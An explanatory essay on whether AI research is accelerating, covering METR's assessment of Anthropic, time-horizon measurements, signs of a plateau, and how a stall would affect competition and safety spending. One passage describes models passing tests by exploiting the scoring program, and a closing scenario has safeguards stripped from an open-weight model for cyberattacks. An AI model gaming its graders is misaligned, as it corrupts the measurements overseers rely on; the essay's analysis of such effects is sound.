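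The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, researchers had no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. Engineers surveyed about Mythos in spring 2026 estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would require a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

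Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. Even an accurate figure would overstate the gain in research effort, because labour is only one of its inputs. But they expect the gain per point to keep rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They also describe how a fast phase could end. If training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then even eliminating that process's compute would only halve the total. Chip software that already runs at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. AI probably helps most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new model designs. Progress could therefore come in spurts that fade when the easy improvements run out.

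### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR tried to establish whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the speedup came from AI, and whether anything would soon hold it back.

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the assessment at length, they could examine test scores of unreleased models, training compute, records of efficiency gains in pre-training and RL, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees and met frequently with two of Anthropic's specialists. Anthropic refused a small number of requests and kept some particularly sensitive subjects out of the interviews. METR takes no payment for such work,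 but AI companies give it free access to their models.

On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised its staff.

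The result depends on which models the calculation includes. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three internal models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Without the newest internal models, Anthropic's own estimate for Haiku 5.5 had been 1.7x. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's alternative analyses ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that adding other labs' models lowered the estimate to 1.4x.

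By a rough calculation, a speedup of 1.9x would require much faster improvement in methods than a speedup of 1.4x. Suppose Anthropic's training compute had been growing 4x a year and its methods had been improving 3x a year, so that effective compute grew 12x. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, progress 1.9 times as fast requires effective compute to grow by 12<sup>1.9</sup>, or about 112x, a year. With training compute still growing 4x, methods would have to improve about 28x a year, far more than any published estimate of past progress. At 1.4 times the old pace, methods would have to improve about 8x a year, which is within the published range. The higher figure could be real, but the index could also exaggerate progress, or the newer models could use more compute for each answer.

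METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's highly uncertain estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, its pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

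That is compatible with Anthropic's position in August. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, though it had become less sure. METR, which also saw a private version of the August report, was more critical. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

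METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute and data, and found no evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new information arrived. It also warned of a "significant risk" that more capable models would speed up progress further. The finding extends only through late 2027, so it does not contradict the earlier forecasts that limits on chips and spending are more likely to slow progress around 2029 or 2030.

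Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose that they rested partly on the removed material. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

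Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Competition is thus one reason that evidence on the speed of the race stays hidden. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

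### Reasons to doubt the doubling

Staff estimates are the weakest evidence for the doubling. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, the reported doubling would meet the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration if it happened over fewer than about 4.5 index points. METR gave the polls little weight because employees put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

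In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and the way it framed its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had also questioned the fourfold figure in April, calling it very unlikely that AI helped as much as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.

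Code output suggests a smaller but still large effect. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a July note, METR's Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone more than double an individual researcher's productivity. As with the polls, individual gains don't translate directly into company gains, because the company's progress also depends on experiments.

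The index mostly covers tasks that a program or another model can grade, and Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks. METR also considered that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But METR might have underestimated the acceleration if automating more research tasks keeps adding speed.

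Before METR's assessment, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos's high scores, suggested that Mythos might simply be a larger model, in which case the jump would be temporary. It also suggested that Anthropic might tune its models to its internal tests. METR's data on training compute are evidence against the larger-model explanation for the year as a whole. They do not rule out tuning, and the estimate is lower when other labs' models are included, which is a reason to take tuning seriously.

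Another forecast, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted early in 2026 that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once expanding RL was no longer cheap. By October, METR had found no sign of this slowdown at Anthropic, though the prediction could still come true in 2027.

According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased their findings. He admits that the released models alone are also consistent with Mythos being a single jump and the pace otherwise not changing. The case for a sustained acceleration therefore depends heavily on unreleased models that nobody outside Anthropic can test freely.

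### Would a faster pace sustain itself?

Some commentators extrapolate from the assessment to estimate when full RSI, with no people involved, could arrive. Mowshowitz thinks it could be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation perhaps by the end of that year. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, was more cautious in May 2026, when he gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

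AI systems could do all the research and still make slower progress each year if r were below 1 or there were too few chips for experiments. The loop could also become self-sustaining while people still did part of the work, if each improvement in AI raised research effort enough.

A doubled pace does not prove that the loop is self-sustaining either, because the labs' inputs were growing at the same time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Because a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it cannot keep growing that fast for long. Some of the 2026 speedup may therefore be a one-time gain from deploying agents across the company. After that, faster progress would have to come from better agents or more chips, and Amodei's proposed waiting period before labs use a new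 model to build the next one would delay better agents.

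## How could anyone tell that progress is levelling off?

Critics and insiders have announced the end of rapid AI progress several times since 2022. They were usually responding to something real, such as a disappointing model, but the top scores kept rising. In its first months, a true plateau would probably look much like these false alarms.

### Earlier claims of a wall

The claim that AI progress is levelling off is often described as "hitting a wall", after Gary Marcus's March 2022 article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that neural networks were unreliable, and that scaling laws only describe past results and might stop holding. GPT-4 came out a year later and did far better than earlier models on most tests, though it still made absurd errors.

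The next claim came from inside the industry in November 2024, when Reuters reported that the big labs were struggling to surpass GPT-4, and The Information described the trouble with Orion, OpenAI's next large model. Altman had told staff to expect a significant improvement, but employees who tried Orion found a much smaller gain than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and perhaps none in programming. Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued, although he had an interest in that view because his new company had far less money than its rivals. The Obsolete Newsletter argued from these reports only that returns to larger pre-training runs were levelling off, and that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, might offer another route. That was a good forecast, since reasoning models then set most of the new records.

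OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It cost 30 times as much per input token as GPT-4o, yet did worse in mathematics and programming than smaller reasoning models. Many observers concluded that very large training runs were no longer worthwhile, and OpenAI withdrew the model from its API that summer. But GPT-4.5 had not gone through the reinforcement learning (RL) that the smaller models had, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of size. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, used even more compute and a great deal of RL, and it had the longest time horizon METR had measured until then.

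GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and many users found it underwhelming. METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread on LessWrong (tdo, 2025). Its 80% time horizon was only 25 minutes. One reader of the thread could not see how any model would reach eight times that in 2025. None did, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026.

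Greenblatt (2025) gave a more measured reading in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had thought the horizon could reach eight hours by then if greatly expanded RL worked well. He saw no very large jumps, even though several training runs had been much bigger than GPT-4's. But the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024, so progress was faster than before, though slower than he had thought possible. GPT-5 was also a poor test of scale, because it was trained with much less compute than GPT-4.5.

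In the cases from 2024 and 2025, people judged the whole field by one company's model or one stage of training. Those who doubted larger pre-training runs were partly right, and OpenAI's choice of a smaller run for GPT-5 suggests that it agreed with them for a while. But they were wrong to extend the claim to AI progress as a whole.

### Why a ceiling is hard to see in advance

Forecasters often describe a levelling-off with a logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S:

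H = E / (1 + E/K)

H is the measured quantity, such as a model's time horizon. E is the value it would have if the exponential trend continued, and K is the ceiling. While E is much smaller than K, the denominator is close to 1 and H follows the trend. Once E is much larger than K, H stays just below K. The table assumes that E doubles every four months.

| Trend value E, as a share of the ceiling K | Shortfall of the measurement below the trend | Doubling time at that moment | When the trend reaches the ceiling |
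|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 4.4 months | In 13 months |
| 25% | 20% | 5 months | In 8 months |
| 50% | 33% | 6 months | In 4 months |
| 100% | 50% | 8 months | Now |
| 200% | 67% | 12 months | 4 months ago |

In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) wrote that its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. They are wider for recent models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a measured horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. A single model's result therefore could not reveal a ceiling until the trend had reached it, when the result would fall short of the trend by a factor of two. A model measured at 16 hours would look almost the same whether the ceiling was 160 hours or 160 years.

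Several models together give a better signal than one. If their errors were independent, the average of four would be accurate to a factor of about 1.4, which would reveal the ceiling about five months sooner. But all the models attempt the same tasks, so they share some of the error. This shared error makes comparisons between two models more precise, but a flaw in the longest tasks would distort the whole recent part of the curve.

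In principle, the doubling time gives an earlier warning, because it lengthens from four months to six when the trend is only at half the ceiling. But six months was the normal pace in 2024, so anyone who saw the doubling time return to it could reasonably call that a slowdown and expect growth to continue.

### S-curves fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. An S-curve stops getting steeper at its inflection point, which for a logistic curve is at half its ceiling. They dated this point to 6 June 2025, eight months before they published, and concluded that a plateau was plausible.

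Ge and colleagues' curve missed METR's values by about 5 minutes on average (root mean square), compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. They minimised the error in minutes, so the newest models, which have the longest horizons, largely determined the fit. METR minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a twofold miss the same weight for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues also had too few models to set some aside as a test. They offered their curve as a "compelling alternative" and did not claim to have refuted METR.

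The curve's ceiling was a little over three hours, judging by OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4, which came out on either side of the inflection date with horizons of 92 and 110 minutes. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was already above that, though its error bar extended below it. Opus 4.6 then measured about 12 hours and Mythos Preview at least 16, which no reasonable error bar could reconcile with the curve. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* used the episode to mock the habit of expecting a trend to bend just when someone analyses it. Its older examples were United Nations forecasters who kept predicting that falling birth rates would stabilise and energy forecasters who kept predicting that solar installations would level off.

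Ge and colleagues had a second model, which the new data have tested less. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. The first curve's inflection point was in November 2024, the month of the reports about Orion, and the model placed the second's in June 2026. The researchers proved that a product of S-curves spaced out in time grows roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. Overall growth can therefore stay steady even if every method reaches a ceiling, provided that a new method arrives in time, and nobody can tell from the past curve whether one will.

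The second model's forecast diverged from METR's only after early July 2026. In November METR published new measurements, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. That counts against a plateau beginning in mid-2026, at least on tasks a program can check. Nearly the same abstract later appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, under the blunter title *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

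A more careful reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes of trend to the data available early in 2026. One was exponential, two could grow faster than that, and one, an S-curve, levelled off. All four fitted about equally well but gave different forecasts. On average, the exponential reached a horizon of one month in September 2028 and the fastest curve reached it in November 2027, while the S-curve almost never did. A member of METR's staff replied that the non-exponential shapes would probably fit badly if the data went back to 2019. The author refitted the models to all the data and still found little difference between them.

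*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varies the assumptions about how long people need for each task. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. METR's data are therefore better evidence about the pace of progress, which is what matters for spotting a plateau, than about how capable any one model is. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, which remains untested, it would have underestimated the length of those tasks, and the true doubling time could differ.

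Equal steps on the scale may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A similar irregularity among longer tasks could make progress appear to stall or leap. The paper does not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart.

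People who distrust all such models can use Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process of unknown cause will on average last about as long again as it already has. Astral Codex Ten counts the present era of AI from 2019, seven years ago, which gives a 22% chance that it ends within two more years (1 − 7/(7 + 2)). The result depends heavily on the starting date. Counting only the faster progress since April 2024 gives about 43%. The law also does not account for anything known about causes, such as the likely slowdown in computing power around 2030.

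### What distorts the measurements

Every benchmark has a maximum score, so scores level off as models approach it. CORE-Bench, which models have nearly mastered, can no longer show much improvement. Errors in the answer key lower the maximum, so a perfect model would score 98% on a test with wrong answers for 2% of its questions. Epoch AI adds harder tests to its Capabilities Index (ECI) so that it can keep measuring progress, but this works only as long as people keep writing harder tests.

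METR's task suite ran into the same problem in 2026. In March, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. One of its statisticians has said that people had been timed on only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks, and that METR had estimated the lengths of the others. An earlier critique, *How to game the METR plot*, made a similar complaint about 2025, when results in the range that mattered depended heavily on 14 tasks.

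When a model's time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in METR's suite, small choices in the method change the estimate a lot. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes using all tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes using only the tasks METR had kept private. Correcting a mistake in the fitting method cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. When METR pretended that Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its record had improved. This happened because METR fits one smooth curve to all the results, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50% success. A few failures on trivial tasks make the curve shallower, so it falls to 50% only at very long tasks. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, so it falls to 50% at shorter tasks.

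Cheating distorts the measured horizon more when the curve is shallow. A model can sometimes pass a test by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, and the evaluator has to decide how to count that. On a curve as shallow as Opus 4.6's, raising the success rate from 50% to 60% about doubles the horizon. If an evaluator failed to notice that one in ten attempts near the horizon had succeeded by cheating, it could report a horizon twice as long as the true one. Stricter checking a year later would then make progress appear to stall.

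Outsiders also see only some of the models. METR measures public models, sometimes long after their release, and its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that it may skip some entirely. Labs keep other models unreleased, and Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration at Anthropic shows up clearly only when these are counted. A lab that paused releases for safety reasons would appear to have stopped making progress.

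### Progress on tests and progress at work

Automatic scoring limits what tests can cover. METR's November update added far longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Success on such work could stall while programming scores kept climbing, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer.

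Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between tests and real work is already large and growing. From the companies' own data, he estimates the 80% horizon for research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. An extrapolation from the ECI and METR's tests gives figures 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and an expert may finish a task up to ten times faster. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the tests would predict.

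OpenAI's other figures seem to contradict him, but both can be true. OpenAI reports that agents' success on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, and that their success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's formula to the four success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months. The same fit gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. The calculation is rough because it extrapolates from long tasks to short ones. It suggests that the agents became able to do much longer tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, so one lab's data can show rapid growth at one level of reliability and very little at another.

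Success rates also vary with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the software that runs its models.

### Six indicators

No single measure could establish a plateau, but six together would make one hard to mistake. The thresholds in the table are judgements, set far enough from the present trend that noise is unlikely to explain a result that crosses them. For example, if time horizons stopped growing for eight months, the best model would have a quarter of the time horizon predicted by a trend that doubles every four months, well outside METR's usual error bars.

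| Indicator | Latest reading | Reading that would suggest a plateau | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ECI score | 169 in October 2026, up 19 points in 14 months | A rise of less than 4 points in a year | Tests too easy; labs holding back their best models |
| METR's 50% time horizon | At least 16 hours in spring 2026; growth on checkable tasks still exponential in November | No increase for eight months on a suite with much longer tasks | Too few long tasks; stricter scoring; models that METR has not measured |
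| Returns to a much larger run | Last clear public cases in 2025: GPT-4.5 disappointed, Grok 4 briefly led | Ten times the compute gives no clear gain, even after full RL | A faulty run; too little RL; a design chosen for low running costs |
| Cost per task | Cost of a given result falling roughly 5x to 10x a year | Old results stop getting cheaper while each new one costs far more | Higher prices because chips are scarce |
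| Time between new leaders | Median of seven weeks, maximum of 98 days, February 2024 to June 2026 | No new leader for more than a year | Pauses for safety or security |
| Spending plans | Big four: about $725 billion in 2026, with forecasts of $1 trillion or more in 2027 | Several labs cancel compute while credit is still cheap | Tight credit; late deliveries |

In late 2026, none of the six indicates a plateau. The ECI is rising by about 16 points a year, slightly above its trend. The evidence on much larger training runs is the weakest, because companies publish so little about them and the last clear cases are more than a year old. Releases remain frequent. GPT-6.2 Astra came out only weeks after Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the lead. Mowshowitz thinks the new model is more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and similar mixed receptions have started talk of AI progress hitting a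 wall before.

GPT-4 stayed at the top for a long time, but progress then sped up. To show that progress is levelling off, another long gap between leading models would therefore need support from indicators that are harder to delay or disguise, mainly the results of a much larger training run.

OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures pre-training error, and it can keep tracking progress after models answer nearly every question on a benchmark. If labs published it alongside training compute, outsiders could see whether a larger run had done as well as the scaling law predicted. A shortfall would be a warning sign only for pre-training, because perplexity does not capture what a model gains from RL. Labs would also have to test every model on the same text, and none of the models could have trained on it, since a model is unusually good at predicting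 text from its training data.

Spending is the best available clue to what the labs know privately. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, and their managers have seen unreleased models. But a company that fears its rivals may keep buying compute after the returns from it have fallen, so high spending is weak evidence that progress continues. A cut would be stronger evidence that progress is levelling off, especially if several labs made one while investors were still eager to lend. The labs would have reason to keep quiet about disappointing results, because much of the money for their compute comes from investors who expect the models to keep improving.

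## If progress stalled, would the companies stop racing?

A plateau would weaken one reason for racing, the fear that a rival's next model will leave everyone else behind. But the companies would still have customers to win and debts to repay, and each might suspect that a competitor was close to a new method. Intel and AMD, the two main makers of processors for personal computers, faced a similar plateau in 2004, when clock speeds, which they had competed over for years, stopped rising.

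### How the clock-speed race ended

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. Buyers used it as a rough guide to performance, so Intel and AMD competed to raise it. Intel's chips went from 5 MHz (million steps per second) in 1979 to 3.8 GHz (billion) in 2004, according to Gruener's *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*. That is a more than 750-fold rise, or about 30% a year. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* (2014) cites predictions from 2002 that processors would reach 30 GHz by 2010.

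This growth ended because current leaking through ever-smaller transistors made faster chips too hot. Semiconductor Digest (2004) reported on 7 May that Intel had dropped Tejas, the planned successor to its Pentium 4. Intel moved its engineers to dual-core chips, which put two processors on one piece of silicon, and brought the launch of those chips forward by 12 to 18 months. In October it cancelled a 4 GHz Pentium 4 that it had postponed once. An analyst quoted in InternetNews' *Intel Changes Course on Desktop, Server Chips* thought Intel could probably have solved the engineering problems with faster single processors, but had found a better use for its money.

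Intel and AMD kept competing. In late May 2005 they launched dual-core desktop chips within days of each other. AMD's cheapest, the X2 4200+, ran at only 2.2 GHz, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD launches desktop dual-core processor Athlon 64 X2*. AMD claimed its new chips improved overall performance by 22%. BetaNews' *AMD Delivers Dual-Core Athlon 64 X2* (2005) noted that Intel was now selling the cheaper product, a reversal of the companies' usual positions. AMD soon added a cheaper model, and on 23 August AMD (2005) challenged Intel to a public contest between their server chips that would also compare energy use. Intel announced that it had 17 multi-core projects under way.

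Clock speeds never returned to their old growth of 30% a year, which would have taken them past 50 GHz by 2014. Intel's Core i7 4790K, announced that June, ran at 4.0 GHz, but it had four processors and used 88 watts, compared with 115 for the 3.8 GHz chip of 2004. Customers did lose some gains in speed. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) found that the speed of a single program had grown by more than 50% a year until about 2004 and much more slowly afterwards.

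The end of the gigahertz race also made Intel work on things it had neglected. The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004) argued that chasing clock speed had made the company late to adopt dual-core designs, 64-bit computing and low-power chips.

AI companies could make a similar change if benchmark scores stopped rising, and compete on price, speed or reliability. But the chipmakers could still fit more transistors on each chip, about 11 times as many in 2014 as in 2004, and they used the extra transistors to build new products. The clock-speed case therefore resembles a stall in pre-training more than a stall in every source of AI progress. Some people in AI also think the winner of their race would gain lasting military or political power, and Intel and AMD had no reason to think that about theirs.

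### Followers would draw level

If the best models stopped improving, a developer six months behind would catch up in about six months at its present pace. Open-weight developers and Chinese labs are both roughly that far behind, though the gap may be larger.

Caputo examined this possibility in 2025, soon after reports of disappointing training runs. He expects that if the leading companies get stuck at the "pretraining frontier", the highest capability that developers can reach by enlarging pre-training runs alone, many others will catch up. The leaders would need fewer of the chips that suit pre-training, so others could buy them more easily. Some of the leaders' researchers would leave to found rival labs. Large technology companies now fund a few labs because the returns to scale are fairly predictable. They might give way to venture investors who make smaller investments in many labs.

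Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) reach a similar result with a mathematical model in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*. Each developer divides its investment among skills such as mathematics and programming, and its payoff is its average win rate against rival models minus its spending. When returns diminish, the next improvement costs a leader more than it costs a follower, so followers can close the gap. In data from LM Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, developers improved most in the categories where they lagged.

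Models with similar overall scores can still have different strengths. In one of the paper's examples, two developers choose between two skills, and each has a different skill in which its investment returns four times as much as the other developer's. Each then invests only in its stronger skill. In the real data, developers also keep particular strengths as the top of the rankings becomes more crowded. Customers who need a particular strength would still have a reason to pay more for it.

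A crowded frontier would be harder to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This rule works best when only a few large companies can build dangerous models. DeepSeek-V3.2 probably falls below the threshold, even though it is far more capable than GPT-4, which is above it. Caputo suggests that regulators group similar models together, or monitor new methods instead of every company. If AI progress stopped altogether, he thinks the existing rules would keep working, since there would be few new capabilities to govern.

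The crowding he described has gone less far than he feared, because reinforcement learning and other methods kept improving the leading models after 2025. His argument would still apply if those methods also stopped producing gains.

### Prices would fall further

AI companies already compete on price while their models are improving. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other, as Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?*. In November, Higgins, in *Downward momentum on AI prices could be coming*, described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 as undercutting Anthropic's prices in the week of its stock-market listing. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, points out that the two companies' best models reach similar scores in most of the charts OpenAI chose to publish, but that OpenAI's reach any given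 score at a much lower price.

Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, suggests in *A Change in AI Strategy* that models have just become a commodity, a product that buyers choose by price because all versions are much alike. He reports that prices fell 41% while token use rose 50%. If both figures describe the same market, customers spent about 12% less in total. But the labs report growing revenue, so the figures probably cover only part of the market. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, sees the price war as good for demand even if it reduces profit margins.

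The leading models were already close in ability. *As AI Gets Cheaper, the Real Business Opportunity Is Shifting* (Jarry, 2026) cites Stanford's finding that four American labs were within 25 points of each other on the Arena leaderboard in March. A 25-point gap means people would prefer the top model's answer to the fourth-placed model's about 54% of the time.

New models still attract customers quickly. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026) reports a finding from Vercel, a company that routes customers' requests to many models, that use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of its launch. In a stall, companies would lose this way of winning customers. Since switching models is easy, buyers could move to the cheapest one that met their needs. Higgins quotes an industry executive who says that supply, not demand, limits the industry today.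 If chips kept arriving after capability stalled, the shortage would ease, and prices could fall towards the cost of running the models.

### Products, geopolitics and military use

Tunguz advises labs in this position to resell other companies' models, control the software customers use to access AI, and collect data on which model handles each request best. That would make the labs more like ordinary software companies, but they would still compete hard.

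A stall could also change the rivalry between the United States and China. Kevin Xu considered this in his newsletter Interconnected about two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024. American export controls hold Chinese developers back mainly by denying them the chips for very large training runs, so the controls would matter less if larger runs stopped producing much better models. Xu also expected the rivalry to cool, at least for a time, because human-level AI would seem further away. Companies would then compete on applications, where he thought China might have a small advantage. Some Chinese startups claimed that their engineers were better at cutting running costs and that China had more experienced product managers.

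Xu called an imminent scaling limit a "small probability event", and it did not occur. He had estimated that China was one to two years behind and expected the gap to widen by 2026. ChinaTalk later estimated the gap at six to seven months, which suggests that Chinese labs can catch up while the frontier is still advancing, so the American lead could weaken even without a stall.

In *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also expects talk of an arms race to fade in its "Plateau" scenario. Officials in Washington and Beijing decide that AI will not give either side a decisive military advantage, but they keep paying for AI-driven hacking tools. This scenario seems optimistic if progress stalls at the level models have now reached, because after the Hugging Face hack, governments have reason to compete over who uses existing models most widely.

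### The effect on safety

Some of these changes would increase the pressure to cut corners, and others would reduce it. The directions in the table are judgements, since nobody has observed a lasting stall among frontier labs.

| Change after a stall | Pressure to cut corners | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New leading models appear less often | Lower | A delay for testing costs less |
| More developers reach the frontier | Higher | Regulators have more companies to watch, and some may be careless |
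| Prices fall | Higher | Less money is left for safety work that customers do not notice |
| Companies concentrate on products | Mixed | Customers want reliable agents, but companies also give agents more access to real systems |
| Governments concentrate on military use | Higher | Secrecy makes outside checks harder |
| Investors withdraw | Higher at first, perhaps lower later | Struggling companies need revenue quickly, but fewer competitors survive |

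If the lead changed less often, the effect would matter most for testing dangerous new capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious one. The leading model now stays on top for a median of seven weeks, so six weeks of extra testing could use up most of that time. If the lead changed once a year, the same tests would take up about an eighth of a model's time in the lead.

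The effect of prices depends on the type of harm. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. One company provides the model, several competing firms build products on it, and both can pay for extra safety training. Each firm's cost per unit is

cost = a + b / n<sup>β</sup>

Here n is the amount of useful safety data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost from errors, and β sets how fast safety data reduces them. Competition generally makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs than its rivals. But the model's provider may spend too little, because its safety work benefits every firm and its negotiated fees capture only part of that benefit. In Tsoy's analysis of several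 providers, price competition lowers those fees. A stall that made models interchangeable would therefore further weaken the provider's incentive to spend on safety.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where the incentives are worse. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to spend considerable amounts on preventing many kinds of accident, but that frontier companies neglect research on rare disasters. As evidence, it cites reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. A plateau would reduce the pressure to rush, but it would not give a company short of money a commercial reason to pay for research on rare disasters.

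### Would it only be a pause?

The main reason to doubt that a plateau would bring any relief is that the companies would keep looking for a way past it. The post *What happens if we have another AI winter*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that OpenAI and DeepMind set out to build human-level AI, not chatbots. Less money might slow them down without changing that aim. Caputo also expects any cap to be temporary, because companies will look for a new method that turns compute into predictable progress.

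In the Plateau scenario, a shortage of good data and money stops progress by late 2026, and most companies turn to products. In 2027, the imaginary leader, FrontierAI, tries one last training run with five times more compute than any earlier public model. In one ending, the model is only slightly better, AI shares crash, and only the biggest companies survive comfortably. In the other, the run succeeds, and within four months a rival releases a similar model with open weights. Other people then remove its safeguards and use it for a wave of cyberattacks.

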